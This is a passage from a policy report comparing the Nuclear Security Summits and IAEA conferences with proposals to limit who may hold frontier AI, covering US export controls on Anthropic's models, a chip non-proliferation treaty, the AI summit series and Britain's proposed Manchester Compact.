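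The case for a closed list was therefore strongest at the first summit. Gift baskets did not yet exist, the main products were two documents that everyone had to accept, and nobody knew whether the leaders of 47 countries could discuss the subject without a public quarrel. By the Seoul summit, it was clear that the format could work, gift baskets had begun and the agenda had widened to include radioactive sources. The organisers could have dropped the closed list then with little risk to the pledges, but they invited only six more countries.

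## Has the IAEA, where every member has a voice, done better?

After the last summit, discussions of nuclear security returned to the IAEA, the forum the objectors had asked for. Cuba and Iran had the same right to speak there as the United States, and no host could exclude them. The agency's conferences have attracted more than twice as many governments as the summits did, and the conference texts contain most of the objectors' principles. But governments have made few new promises at the IAEA. They could not agree on a joint declaration about nuclear security in 2024, and apparently could not agree on their yearly nuclear security resolution in 2026.

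### Four open conferences

The IAEA's closest equivalent to a summit is its International Conference on Nuclear Security (ICONS). Ministers or their stand-ins give national statements at the start, and until 2024 they also issued a declaration. Officials, academics and campaigners spend the rest of the week in panels and technical sessions.

| Year | Attendance | Ministers' declaration | New commitments |
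|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 125 states, 34 ministers | Yes | None in the declaration |
| 2016 | 139 states, 47 ministers | Yes | Some countries promised to consolidate or eliminate weapons-usable material |
| 2020 | 53 ministers, a record | Yes | Fewer than at the summits |
| 2024 | More than 130 states | No | National announcements and a handful of joint initiatives |

These details come from Findlay, Roth's *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security* (2024), and Davenport's *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* (2024).

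Only about a quarter of the states at the 2013 conference sent a minister, and about a third did in 2016. *Reviving political momentum to strengthen global nuclear security* (2019), a European Leadership Network commentary, took this as a sign that leaders were losing interest and called the conferences' declarations "underwhelming". The 2013 declaration urged governments to secure their nuclear material and join the relevant treaties, but committed none of them to a specific step. Roth blames political dynamics within the IAEA and contrasts the result with the hundreds of national and joint promises made at the summits.

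The conferences did better at attracting specialists. Participants presented 165 papers in 2013 and 314 in 2016. Findlay noticed a dramatic increase in submissions from the Asia-Pacific region, especially from Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia and Thailand, even though three of those four countries had stayed out of INFCIRC/869, the summit pledge to follow the agency's security advice. The agency also held smaller technical meetings. In 2014, people from 76 member states attended one on nuclear forensics, a subject Pakistan had not wanted on the summit agenda.

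The IAEA's open forum did little to satisfy the critics on disarmament. At the 2013 conference in Vienna, Russia's ambassador protested that disarmament and military material did not belong there. Brazil and its partners wanted them included, and had already seen the American organisers keep disarmament off the summits' agenda. In 2016 Russia complained that the declaration put too little emphasis on the prerogatives of states, and many developing countries would have sympathised with that. Russia let both the 2013 and 2016 declarations pass.

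### One objection in 2024

Australia and Kazakhstan led the drafting of a declaration for the fourth conference, in May 2024. Roth reports, citing diplomats who took part, that consensus became impossible when Iran objected to language that included promoting gender diversity. Every other government was prepared to support it. Similar language first appeared in the 2020 declaration, which Iran did not block, and it is unclear why Iran's position changed.

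Instead, the conference's co-presidents, from Australia and Kazakhstan, issued a statement that any member state could support. They presented it at the opening, according to the covering letter in the IAEA's *Communication dated 23 July 2024 received from the Co-Chairs* (2024), so the attempt at consensus had already failed before the ministers spoke. The relevant paragraph contains a promise to promote "equitable geographical distribution and gender equality" in the agency's security work.

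Davenport describes this text as the failed draft declaration under another name, but Roth describes it as more ambitious, with elements that the co-presidents could never have got into a consensus document.

Either way, the dispute is poor evidence of non-aligned suspicion. The reported obstacle did not concern invitations, disarmament, peaceful use or hidden obligations, and the other non-aligned governments did not share Iran's objection. The co-presidents also accommodated the older complaints in their text. They left responsibility for nuclear security "entirely" with each state, called progress on disarmament "critically needed", and kept expert reviews and donations voluntary. They also promised that security measures would not "hamper" cooperation on peaceful uses, a verb the Group of 77 often used.

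The failure is better evidence about consensus. Iran blocked a text that everybody else was ready to accept, which is what American officials had feared when they kept the summits small. The summits also worked by consensus, so any participant could have blocked a text there, but the hosts had chosen the participants.

### Who supported the replacement?

By July 2024, 76 member states, fewer than three-fifths of those that had attended, had aligned themselves with the co-presidents' statement. Evidently, some states that had been ready to accept a declaration did not want to endorse the statement that replaced it.

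Thirty-six of the 76 had never been invited to a summit, and 14 of those belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, including Colombia, Ghana, Nepal, Peru and Sudan. By comparison, no uninvited member of the movement has joined any of the four main summit circulars. This large difference supports the officials who blamed the pledges' origins, even though the comparison is not quite fair. The 2024 statement requires much less than INFCIRC/869 does, and many governments were probably glad to rescue a conference they had just attended.

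Many of the familiar critics did not align themselves with the statement. They include Cuba, Iran, Libya, Nicaragua and Venezuela, which had objected to the mention of the first summit in 2010, as well as Egypt, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. Brazil did align itself, along with eight of the other fifteen signatories of the 2016 disarmament statement. A state's absence does not necessarily mean it opposed the text, since Lithuania and Sweden are also missing and neither had any evident objection to it.

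One paragraph of the statement met a small part of Brazil's earlier request about military stocks. It called on states with HEU or separated plutonium "in any application", which includes warheads, to secure and account for it. Six nuclear-armed states supported this: Britain, China, France, India, Israel and the United States. But the accounting was to be done "by and in the relevant State", without the reports to others that Brazil's group had wanted in 2014. The statement left disarmament itself to "all relevant fora", which was roughly Washington's answer at the summits.

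Roth suggests that governments should stop measuring success by whether they produce a consensus document, since giving up full agreement can be worthwhile if it leads to a stronger text. An ICONS statement would then resemble a gift basket, except that every member could take part in drafting it. Governments also tried gift baskets at the 2024 conference, but Roth found that few countries signed up to joint initiatives and that the commitments were weak. For instance, Belgium and the United States announced a revised version of their pledge on insider threats, but it still does not commit anyone to a specific protective measure.

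The national announcements were more concrete. Kazakhstan had converted one of its research reactors to low-enriched fuel. Japan had tightened its computer security rules and would soon receive IAEA reviewers. No other country with weapons-usable material had a review scheduled. David Turk, the US deputy energy secretary, said the United States had helped dispose of 160 kilograms of such material abroad since 2020.

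### The treaty review and the four-year plan

The agency's members have had less trouble with slower, more technical work. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material required a review conference in 2021, five years after it entered into force. The parties met in 2022 instead, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and still concluded that the amended convention was adequate.

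That modest conclusion left the treaty unchanged and added no obligations, which should have pleased governments that worried about theirs growing without their consent. Before the review, the commentary for the European Leadership Network had urged the parties not to treat the meeting as a formality and to agree on further reviews, which the treaty allows but does not require. The first of these is planned for April 2027.

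Countries are still joining the Amendment, with Liberia and Mongolia ratifying it in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025). The agency also held regional workshops, including one in Havana, to encourage others to join, so Cuba's objections to the summits did not extend to the treaty the summits had promoted.

IAEA staff draft a four-year Nuclear Security Plan after consulting member states. The Board then approves it and the General Conference takes note of it. For the 2026–2029 plan, the staff met governments separately and in groups, surveyed people who had attended the 2024 conference, and met online with the chairs of its technical sessions to collect ideas. The 76 states had asked the agency to take their statement into account, and the Group of 77 set out its own conditions in April 2025, including voluntary funding.

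This is much closer to what the objectors wanted than the summits' action plan for the IAEA, which some fifty governments wrote among themselves. The staff intended to submit the new plan to the Board in September 2025, but their report dates from that July, too early to show whether the Board approved it.

Demand for the agency's expert reviews has held up reasonably well. Findlay counted an average of 3.6 missions a year on physical protection between 1996 and 2016, with a record six in 2016, and about four a year afterwards. The pandemic interrupted the missions, but the agency completed five in the year to June 2025. Findlay also found growing interest from small countries that had only radioactive sources. The agency was short of qualified experts to send. Some of the larger states kept declining to invite reviewers, and by 2018 fewer than a third of the agency's members had ever received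 a mission.

### Attacks on nuclear facilities

Iran added a new grievance to the older ones after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. On 8 September 2026 its delegation told the Board that it "cannot credibly consider" nuclear security while staying silent about attacks on Iran (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, published by Iran's mission in Vienna, 2026). The delegation asked what nuclear security could mean if nobody acted against strikes on facilities under IAEA safeguards. It pointed out that the United States was a depositary of the NPT and that Israel had never joined the treaty. It also complained that breaches of confidentiality had exposed information that others then used for sabotage.

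The argument is stronger than its source might suggest. Nuclear security has traditionally dealt with terrorists and thieves rather than military attacks by states, and the earlier ICONS declarations emphasised non-state actors. But the 2024 statement said that "any attacks or threats of attacks" on peaceful nuclear facilities may compromise nuclear security, and cited IAEA decisions on the subject going back to 1985. Israel and the United States supported that statement about thirteen months before they struck Iran. They could reply that it covers only facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes". In January 2024 the non-aligned leaders had condemned all attacks on nuclear facilities, so Iran was much closer to the rest of the movement on this point than it was on gender.

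The Board has spoken out about attacks elsewhere, passing seven resolutions on Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion, according to Bulin in *Reuters*. The seventh condemned attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure as a threat to nuclear security and passed by 20 votes to 4, with 10 abstentions. The United States voted against such a resolution for the first time, alongside Russia, China and Niger.

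Iran's record weakens its case. If Davenport is right that the co-presidents reissued the draft declaration, Iran blocked a consensus text about attacks on nuclear facilities because of an unrelated paragraph. Since the 2025 strikes, it has also refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites or to give updated reports on its nuclear material. The agency cannot verify what has happened to that material as a result, which is a security problem as well as a safeguards one. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that safe access was "materially impossible" because of the strikes.

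The day after Iran's speech, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report the country to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Association expects little to follow, because Russia and China can veto Council action.

Russia has been no more consistent than the United States. On 18 September it urged the agency to respond to strikes on nuclear facilities, especially those under safeguards, according to RIA Novosti's *Ульянов призвал МАГАТЭ отреагировать на удары по ядерным объектам* (2026). Six days later its ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, called a General Conference resolution "shameful" for urging Russia to stop attacking Ukraine's nuclear power industry. Although Russian forces had seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in 2022, he said Russia had never attacked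 a nuclear site in Ukraine, according to Feshchuk's *Ульянов* (2026).

Universal membership has not made these disputes more equal. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* reports that Iran, Russia and China withdrew a draft resolution on attacks against nuclear sites at the 2025 General Conference under American pressure. The same conference adopted a resolution on Ukraine by 62 votes to 7, with 46 abstentions, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian MFA welcomes adoption of IAEA resolution on nuclear safety* (2025). Every member had a vote, but a powerful government could still discourage others from bringing a resolution to a vote. Some critics of the summits had expected an open forum to protect them from such pressure.

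### The General Conference of 2026

The General Conference adopted its yearly resolution on nuclear security in September 2024, four months after the failure at ICONS (IAEA, *Nuclear Security*, 2024). It adopted another in 2025, when members failed to agree on some of their other customary resolutions. The IAEA's list of documents from that session includes resolutions on nuclear security, nuclear and radiation safety, and nuclear science and its applications. It shows none on technical cooperation in general or on strengthening safeguards, although one entry has no title.

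In September 2026 the members did worse. RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) reports that on the last day of the session, Russia's mission in Vienna announced that they had not agreed on any of the five traditional resolutions. According to Life.ru's *Постпред Ульянов* (2026), the European Union's closing statement also acknowledged that members had failed, for the second year running, to agree on updating the technical resolutions. This is a Russian outlet's summary of the statement, but it suggests that two opposing sides gave similar accounts of the failure.

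Nuclear security was very probably the subject of one of the five affected resolutions. The Russian mission listed five subjects: the development of peaceful nuclear energy, safeguards, safety, security and technical cooperation. Life.ru's list of affected resolutions, in its report of a later interview with Ulyanov, leaves out security, but it names only four subjects, so the omission may be an accident.

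The mission gave no reason for the failure, but the most likely reason is the quarrel over Iran. The Board had reported Iran to the Security Council five days before the conference opened. On the fourth day of the conference, RIA Novosti reported an Iranian call to suspend the United States from the agency. These events are evidence of a bitter atmosphere, but they don't prove what held up each text.

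Suspicion of nuclear security in particular is a less convincing explanation for the deadlock. The deadlock also affected technical cooperation, which few developing countries would have sacrificed to make a point about security. Members had already failed to agree on the security resolution in 2015.

Consensus is customary in these negotiations but not required. A committee of all the members tries to reach it, but if that fails, the draft can still go to the full conference for a decision, as the IAEA explains. The 2026 conference adopted the contested resolution on Ukraine and an Egyptian one calling for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026). Governments could presumably have voted on nuclear security too, but they seem to have preferred no new text to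 one adopted by a divided vote.

The immediate damage is probably small. In a speech to the UN after the 2025 session, published as EEAS's *EU Statement*, the European Union said that the resolutions members had failed to renew remained in effect as adopted the year before. By the same reasoning, the 2025 resolution on nuclear security still guides the agency. But the text will gradually go out of date, and the agency depends on it heavily. In its 2025 report to members, the agency cited the previous year's resolution, which has at least 65 operative paragraphs, almost paragraph by paragraph to justify its activities.

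### Would a closed forum have done better?

Much of the decline had little to do with which states took part. Cooperation between Russia and the United States was already collapsing by the end of 2016. The pandemic stopped most travel and in-person meetings within weeks of the 2020 conference. Then the war in Ukraine brought fighting to an operating nuclear power station and made negotiations in Vienna harder.

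The governments that had run the summits also lost interest, and uninvited states can hardly be blamed for that. Roth reports that India never held the 2018 summit on terrorism it had promised, and that many of the action plans for international institutions remained incomplete. In 2024 the United States did not send a cabinet member to ICONS, for the first time in at least a decade.

Yet the IAEA's conferences were already producing less than the summits when conditions were good. In 2013, when Obama was still closely involved and neither the pandemic nor the fighting in Ukraine had begun, the ministers issued a declaration with no specific commitments. In 2016 the summit and the IAEA conference, ICONS, took place within nine months of each other, in much the same political climate. The summit, without Russia, produced 21 joint pledges and a long list of national ones. ICONS met that December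 with nearly three times as many states, and Roth writes that it left open whether the conferences could replace the summits.

The summits did better in the 2016 comparison, but not necessarily because their guest list was closed. They brought together presidents and prime ministers, while most delegations at ICONS did not include a minister. Nobody has yet invited the leaders of every IAEA member to a meeting on nuclear security, so the effect of the closed guest list cannot be separated from the effect of leaders attending. The 2024 statement asked the agency to hold the next conference after four years and encouraged all members to send ministers, but did not ask for presidents.

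## What does the precedent show about limits on who may hold frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) uses the term for the largest models yet trained, which may pose serious risks to national security. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that a developer's computers adjust during training. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, and people can take weights out of a building as easily as any other computer file. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download.

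A government with security worries can restrict who uses a frontier model, who has a copy of its weights, or who can buy the chips to train one. The US AI diffusion rule of January 2025 restricted exports of advanced chips and some weights, but the government has since rescinded it. In June 2026 the government restricted use instead, for less than three weeks. Belfield proposes a treaty that would restrict chips.

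### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic, an American company, released its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put both under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), his letter applied the controls everywhere outside the United States and to all foreigners inside it. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or got round its safeguards. The administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

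*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order applied even to foreigners on Anthropic's staff. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide. Two weeks later, Lutnick let the company offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

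During the dispute, Lutnick suggested to the G7 that "trusted partners" should have privileged access to the newest American models. CEPA, a Washington research institute, thought cooperation among allies might be the only realistic course, but warned that access would then become a privilege. It also doubted that a complete ban on foreign users was practical, and mentioned reports that China had gained access to Mythos anyway.

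### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes two new institutions. An International AI Agency, like the IAEA, would set safety and security standards for training frontier models and check that governments and companies followed them. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later met the standards could start buying again.

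The agreement could work with few members because few countries make the chips and the machines that produce them. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. The controls would cover less than 1% of high-end chips. Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024, and both institutions remain proposals.

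He admits that critics could object to the agreement as they do to the NPT, for "setting up an unfair divide" between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. He expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it. He replies that the United States has restricted chip exports since October 2022 and will continue to, whereas the agreement would at least give China a way to get the restrictions loosened. This makes the agreement look better than the present controls, but it doesn't address the charge of unfairness.

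*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. But Belfield's models are the IAEA and the NPT, and the main proposal for a permanent series of AI summits borrows mostly from the G7, the G20 and the UN climate conferences. Neither uses the Nuclear Security Summits as its precedent. The parallels with those summits are therefore this report's inferences from the two records, not conclusions reached by AI specialists.

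### A forum outside the UN

The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, resembled the Washington summit of 2010. Britain chose the 28 participants, and ten of them were members of the Non-Aligned Movement, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. All 28 signed a declaration on the first day. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders agreed on a further statement about safety testing.

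Later hosts broadened the AI summit series. More than 60 participants endorsed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The United States and Britain refused, which the same work attributes to the statement's references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with aims that ranged from science to human capital. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) says that membership had "bloated" since 2023 and that safety and security, once the whole agenda, now had to compete with promises to spread AI faster. American officials had feared this kind of outcome when they kept the nuclear summits small.

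*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed a remedy before the Paris summit. A core group of leading AI countries would negotiate on the most advanced systems, with the big AI companies taking part, perhaps as observers. A wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. Core members would have to meet published criteria, such as having leading AI developers in their jurisdiction. That would be an improvement on the nuclear summits, whose hosts never published their criteria.

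The memo's provisional core group consists of fifteen countries and the European Union. Only India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. The group includes no African or Latin American country, although the Bletchley summit had included three from Africa and two from Latin America. The memo acknowledges the common criticism that such groups are "a small club of rich countries". It recommends regular contact with the UN and says the series should take account of the Global South, but its two-track proposal would still leave most developing countries to discuss AI's benefits while others negotiated over its dangers. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler et al., 2026) renewed that proposal after the New Delhi summit.

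Developing countries now have a forum they prefer, the UN. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Uruguay spoke there for the Group of 77 (G77) and China, whose *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" and argued that governance cannot succeed if only those with the greatest technological capabilities shape it. In April the G77 (2026) had asked for travel support to help developing countries attend. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) also rejected decisions by "a handful of large economies alone".

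The Group of 77 did not criticise the AI summits by name, much as the Non-Aligned Movement never mentioned the nuclear summits in its main texts on nuclear security. It also had less reason to say that anyone had bypassed the UN. The IAEA was more than fifty years old when Obama invited leaders to Washington, whereas Bletchley came more than two and a half years before the UN's Geneva meeting. The objection would be stronger against a core group that began negotiating now. But the UN's claim to be the natural home for such talks is still fragile. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and that some specialists found the first one abstract.

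Excluded states also have an option they lacked in 2010. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai. Governments that resented the nuclear summits could complain in Vienna, but no rival power offered them another organisation to join.

### Who keeps the strongest models

Brazil and its partners objected that the nuclear powers wanted to secure other countries' material while keeping their own weapons. American policy on AI is open to a similar complaint. The June order barred only foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although a flaw in the safeguards would be just as useful to an American criminal. Belfield's agreement would let compliant countries keep training larger models. A UN scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in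 the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so limits on newcomers would preserve a very unequal distribution.

But the Group of 77 asked for computing infrastructure, finance, training and technology transfer so that its own members could have more AI, and did not ask the leading states to give anything up. Brazil, by contrast, wanted the nuclear powers to have fewer weapons. The Group of 77's demand is in principle easier to satisfy, because a rich country can share a model and still have it. It is also harder to reconcile with a security policy meant to restrict the best models to a few holders.

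China speaks alongside the Group of 77 about the concentration of AI, although it is one of the two countries where AI is concentrated.

### Access for development

The Group of 77 told the Geneva meeting that artificial intelligence is "first and foremost, a development issue," and mentioned health, education, farming and public administration. Tanner and colleagues report that in the written consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. About 100 states have sent representatives to a separate UN group of friends on AI capacity-building.

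There is no documented case of a summit measure denying a developing country a peaceful use of nuclear technology. With AI, users have already lost access, though because of one government rather than a summit. For eighteen days, and without warning, nobody abroad could use Fable 5, even for harmless purposes such as homework. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the withdrawal arbitrary and abrupt. He took it as a sign that those in charge no longer cared about the strategy behind Washington's own AI export programme.

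Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the order treated allies as adversaries and encouraged them to build their own AI. Some 46 countries were already publicly funding about 135 such projects. Kerry had heard foreign diplomats complain before the order, because Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a Mythos model, was at first open only to American participants. Asia Times describes the participants as mostly technology companies, which were to use the model to fix weaknesses in essential digital systems, while countries outside the project had similar weaknesses but did not get this help.

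The best-known protest came from Europe, where Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". The Group of 77 made a statement in Geneva less than a week after Washington lifted the controls, but did not mention them. Its members may have considered a quarrel between Washington and an American company less of a problem than having too few computers. The group did insist on "policy space", which a government loses if its hospitals and ministries depend on a model that another government can switch off.

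Denying access to frontier AI would also affect more users than denying access to highly enriched uranium did. Only a few countries had the uranium, and most could replace it with a safer fuel. A ban on frontier models could affect almost any office or laboratory, though many could manage with a somewhat weaker model.

### When voluntary standards become conditions

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licences. Ten days later, after Anthropic had declined to pause its release, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required the company to get permission to serve foreigners. Nothing in the history of the nuclear pledges moved from request to compulsion nearly as fast. But the controls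 applied to a company under its own country's law, whereas the non-aligned states worried about standards spreading from one group of governments to another.

Belfield's plan openly describes that kind of spread. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to test their models, protect their weights and publish plans for severe risks, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Governments there agreed to work on common risk thresholds. Belfield suggests that later summits could turn such agreements into shared standards, the new agency could then monitor them, and chip-producing states could finally withhold chips from countries outside the system.

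Critics of the 2014 nuclear pledge, INFCIRC/869, feared a similar sequence, but there is no sign that anyone has held a state to that pledge without its consent. An AI standard enforced through the chip supply would be much harder to ignore. The Group of 77 accepts that AI should be safe, secure and overseen by people, but says these principles need "concrete support to ensure that all countries can implement them". Without that support, even a careful country could fail an entry requirement because it could not afford a testing institute.

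### Where the comparison fails

The nuclear summits' most solid achievement was removing material from particular places, as when officials shipped Chile's highly enriched uranium out of the country in 2010. This has no real counterpart once a model's weights have leaked, because the thief may make more copies and nobody can show that the last one is gone. Protection therefore has to prevent the theft in the first place.

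Belfield replies that training requires physical infrastructure, even if the resulting model is not a physical object. By 2030, on the trends he cites, the largest training run could use tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors could notice that. The chip industry is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in its supply chain have between one and three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This is a good argument that limits on building frontier models could be enforced, but it is weaker for theft, because someone who steals a trained model doesn't need to train it. Belfield also says that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for huge data centres.

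AI also differs from nuclear technology in how quickly others catch up. Enriching uranium remains difficult however many countries have done it, but open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. During the June dispute, CEPA expected Chinese systems to match Fable 5 within months, many with fewer safeguards and all beyond the reach of American export controls. A limit on who holds the newest model may therefore bring only a short delay. That delay could still be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair vulnerable software, but the restriction would have to be renewed with every generation of models, and each renewal would cause resentment again.

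It also matters which states are left out. The participants in the nuclear summits held about 98% of the world's nuclear material, so the summits covered nearly all of it even without a hundred states. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is the more likely starting point for AI. Such an agreement would exclude one of the two states best able to defeat its purpose.

Governments also don't hold most frontier models. A president could promise to give up a stock of uranium because the state owned or controlled it. In June the American government had to ask a private company to hold back, and then needed a legal order. France invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch with the G7 leaders that month, and Velasco and colleagues want the leading companies in their core group. Including companies makes agreements more practical, but it would give a few firms a voice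 that most governments lack. The Group of 77 insists that member states must remain at the centre.

AI has no equivalent of the NPT's bargain. No group of countries has renounced frontier models in return for access to their benefits and a promise that the leaders will disarm. Critics of the nuclear summits could cite Articles IV and VI of the treaty, but critics of AI restrictions can appeal only to general principles. AI also has no inspectorate like the IAEA. The co-chairs of the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI chose not to recommend policies in its first report, for fear of politicising the evidence. A treaty limiting who could hold frontier AI would have to create both the bargain and the inspectorate.

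### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September 2026 that he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global AI agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he gave the project a name, the "Manchester Compact", and four aims, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

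- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

Only the last of these touches on who may hold a model, and it doesn't define "bad actor" or specify who would decide. It could mean better protection against theft, checks on customers, or a list of countries. The nuclear precedent suggests that developing states would accept protection against theft fairly readily but fight a list of countries. The announcement does not mention weights, chips or export controls.

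The other three aims mostly put duties on the developers, which gives the compact a better starting position than the nuclear summits had. Brazil's group had asked the nuclear powers, without success, to report on the security of their arsenals. Burnham is asking those who have the dangerous technology to report on it and let outsiders check. Weight security would fit among these duties, and the companies that signed in Seoul have already promised it. But Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

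Britain has not yet made these duties law. It wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes some practical sense because companies can move abroad. But other governments may find the request more persuasive if Britain first imposes the duties on developers within its reach, including Google DeepMind in London.

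The announcement does not specify which states could join. The G20 is broader than the G7 and includes India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, all non-aligned, as well as Brazil, China and the African Union, but most governments have no seat of their own. If G20 members wrote the compact and then invited everyone else to sign, they would repeat the nuclear summits' approach to their circulars, which hardly any outsider joined. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* reports that states absent from the summits refused to build on the summits' conclusions at the IAEA's ministerial conference in December 2016. By contrast, 36 of the states Washington never invited supported the 2024 nuclear security statement, which came out of an open conference. Britain could apply that lesson by taking a draft to the UN Dialogue in May 2027, while there was still time to change it.

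The drafting has begun more narrowly. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Henry de Zoete, its director (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*), was a main co-author of the 2025 memo that proposed a core group of AI-leading countries. According to the memo, its authors did not all agree with every recommendation, and nothing published so far shows that the compact will have such a group. The standards are "for discussion", so others may still change them.

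Opt-in pledges would let willing states promise more without waiting for the rest, as gift baskets did. That would help because the G20 works by consensus, and the United States and Britain both refused to endorse the Paris text. But the method suits some duties better than others. A company that guards its weights gets most of the benefit whatever its rivals do, much as Tobey said of states and their nuclear material. A company that delays a release for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Belfield expects governments to worry about being undercut in this way. For duties of that kind, the leading developers' countries would need to commit themselves together, however many states without frontier companies signed.

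Burnham has offered other countries the institute's expertise to help make frontier models safe. This offer resembles the training the IAEA provides, which developing states have welcomed even while distrusting the summits. But the published terms contain nothing about computing power, finance or technology transfer, which were most of what the Group of 77 asked for in Geneva.
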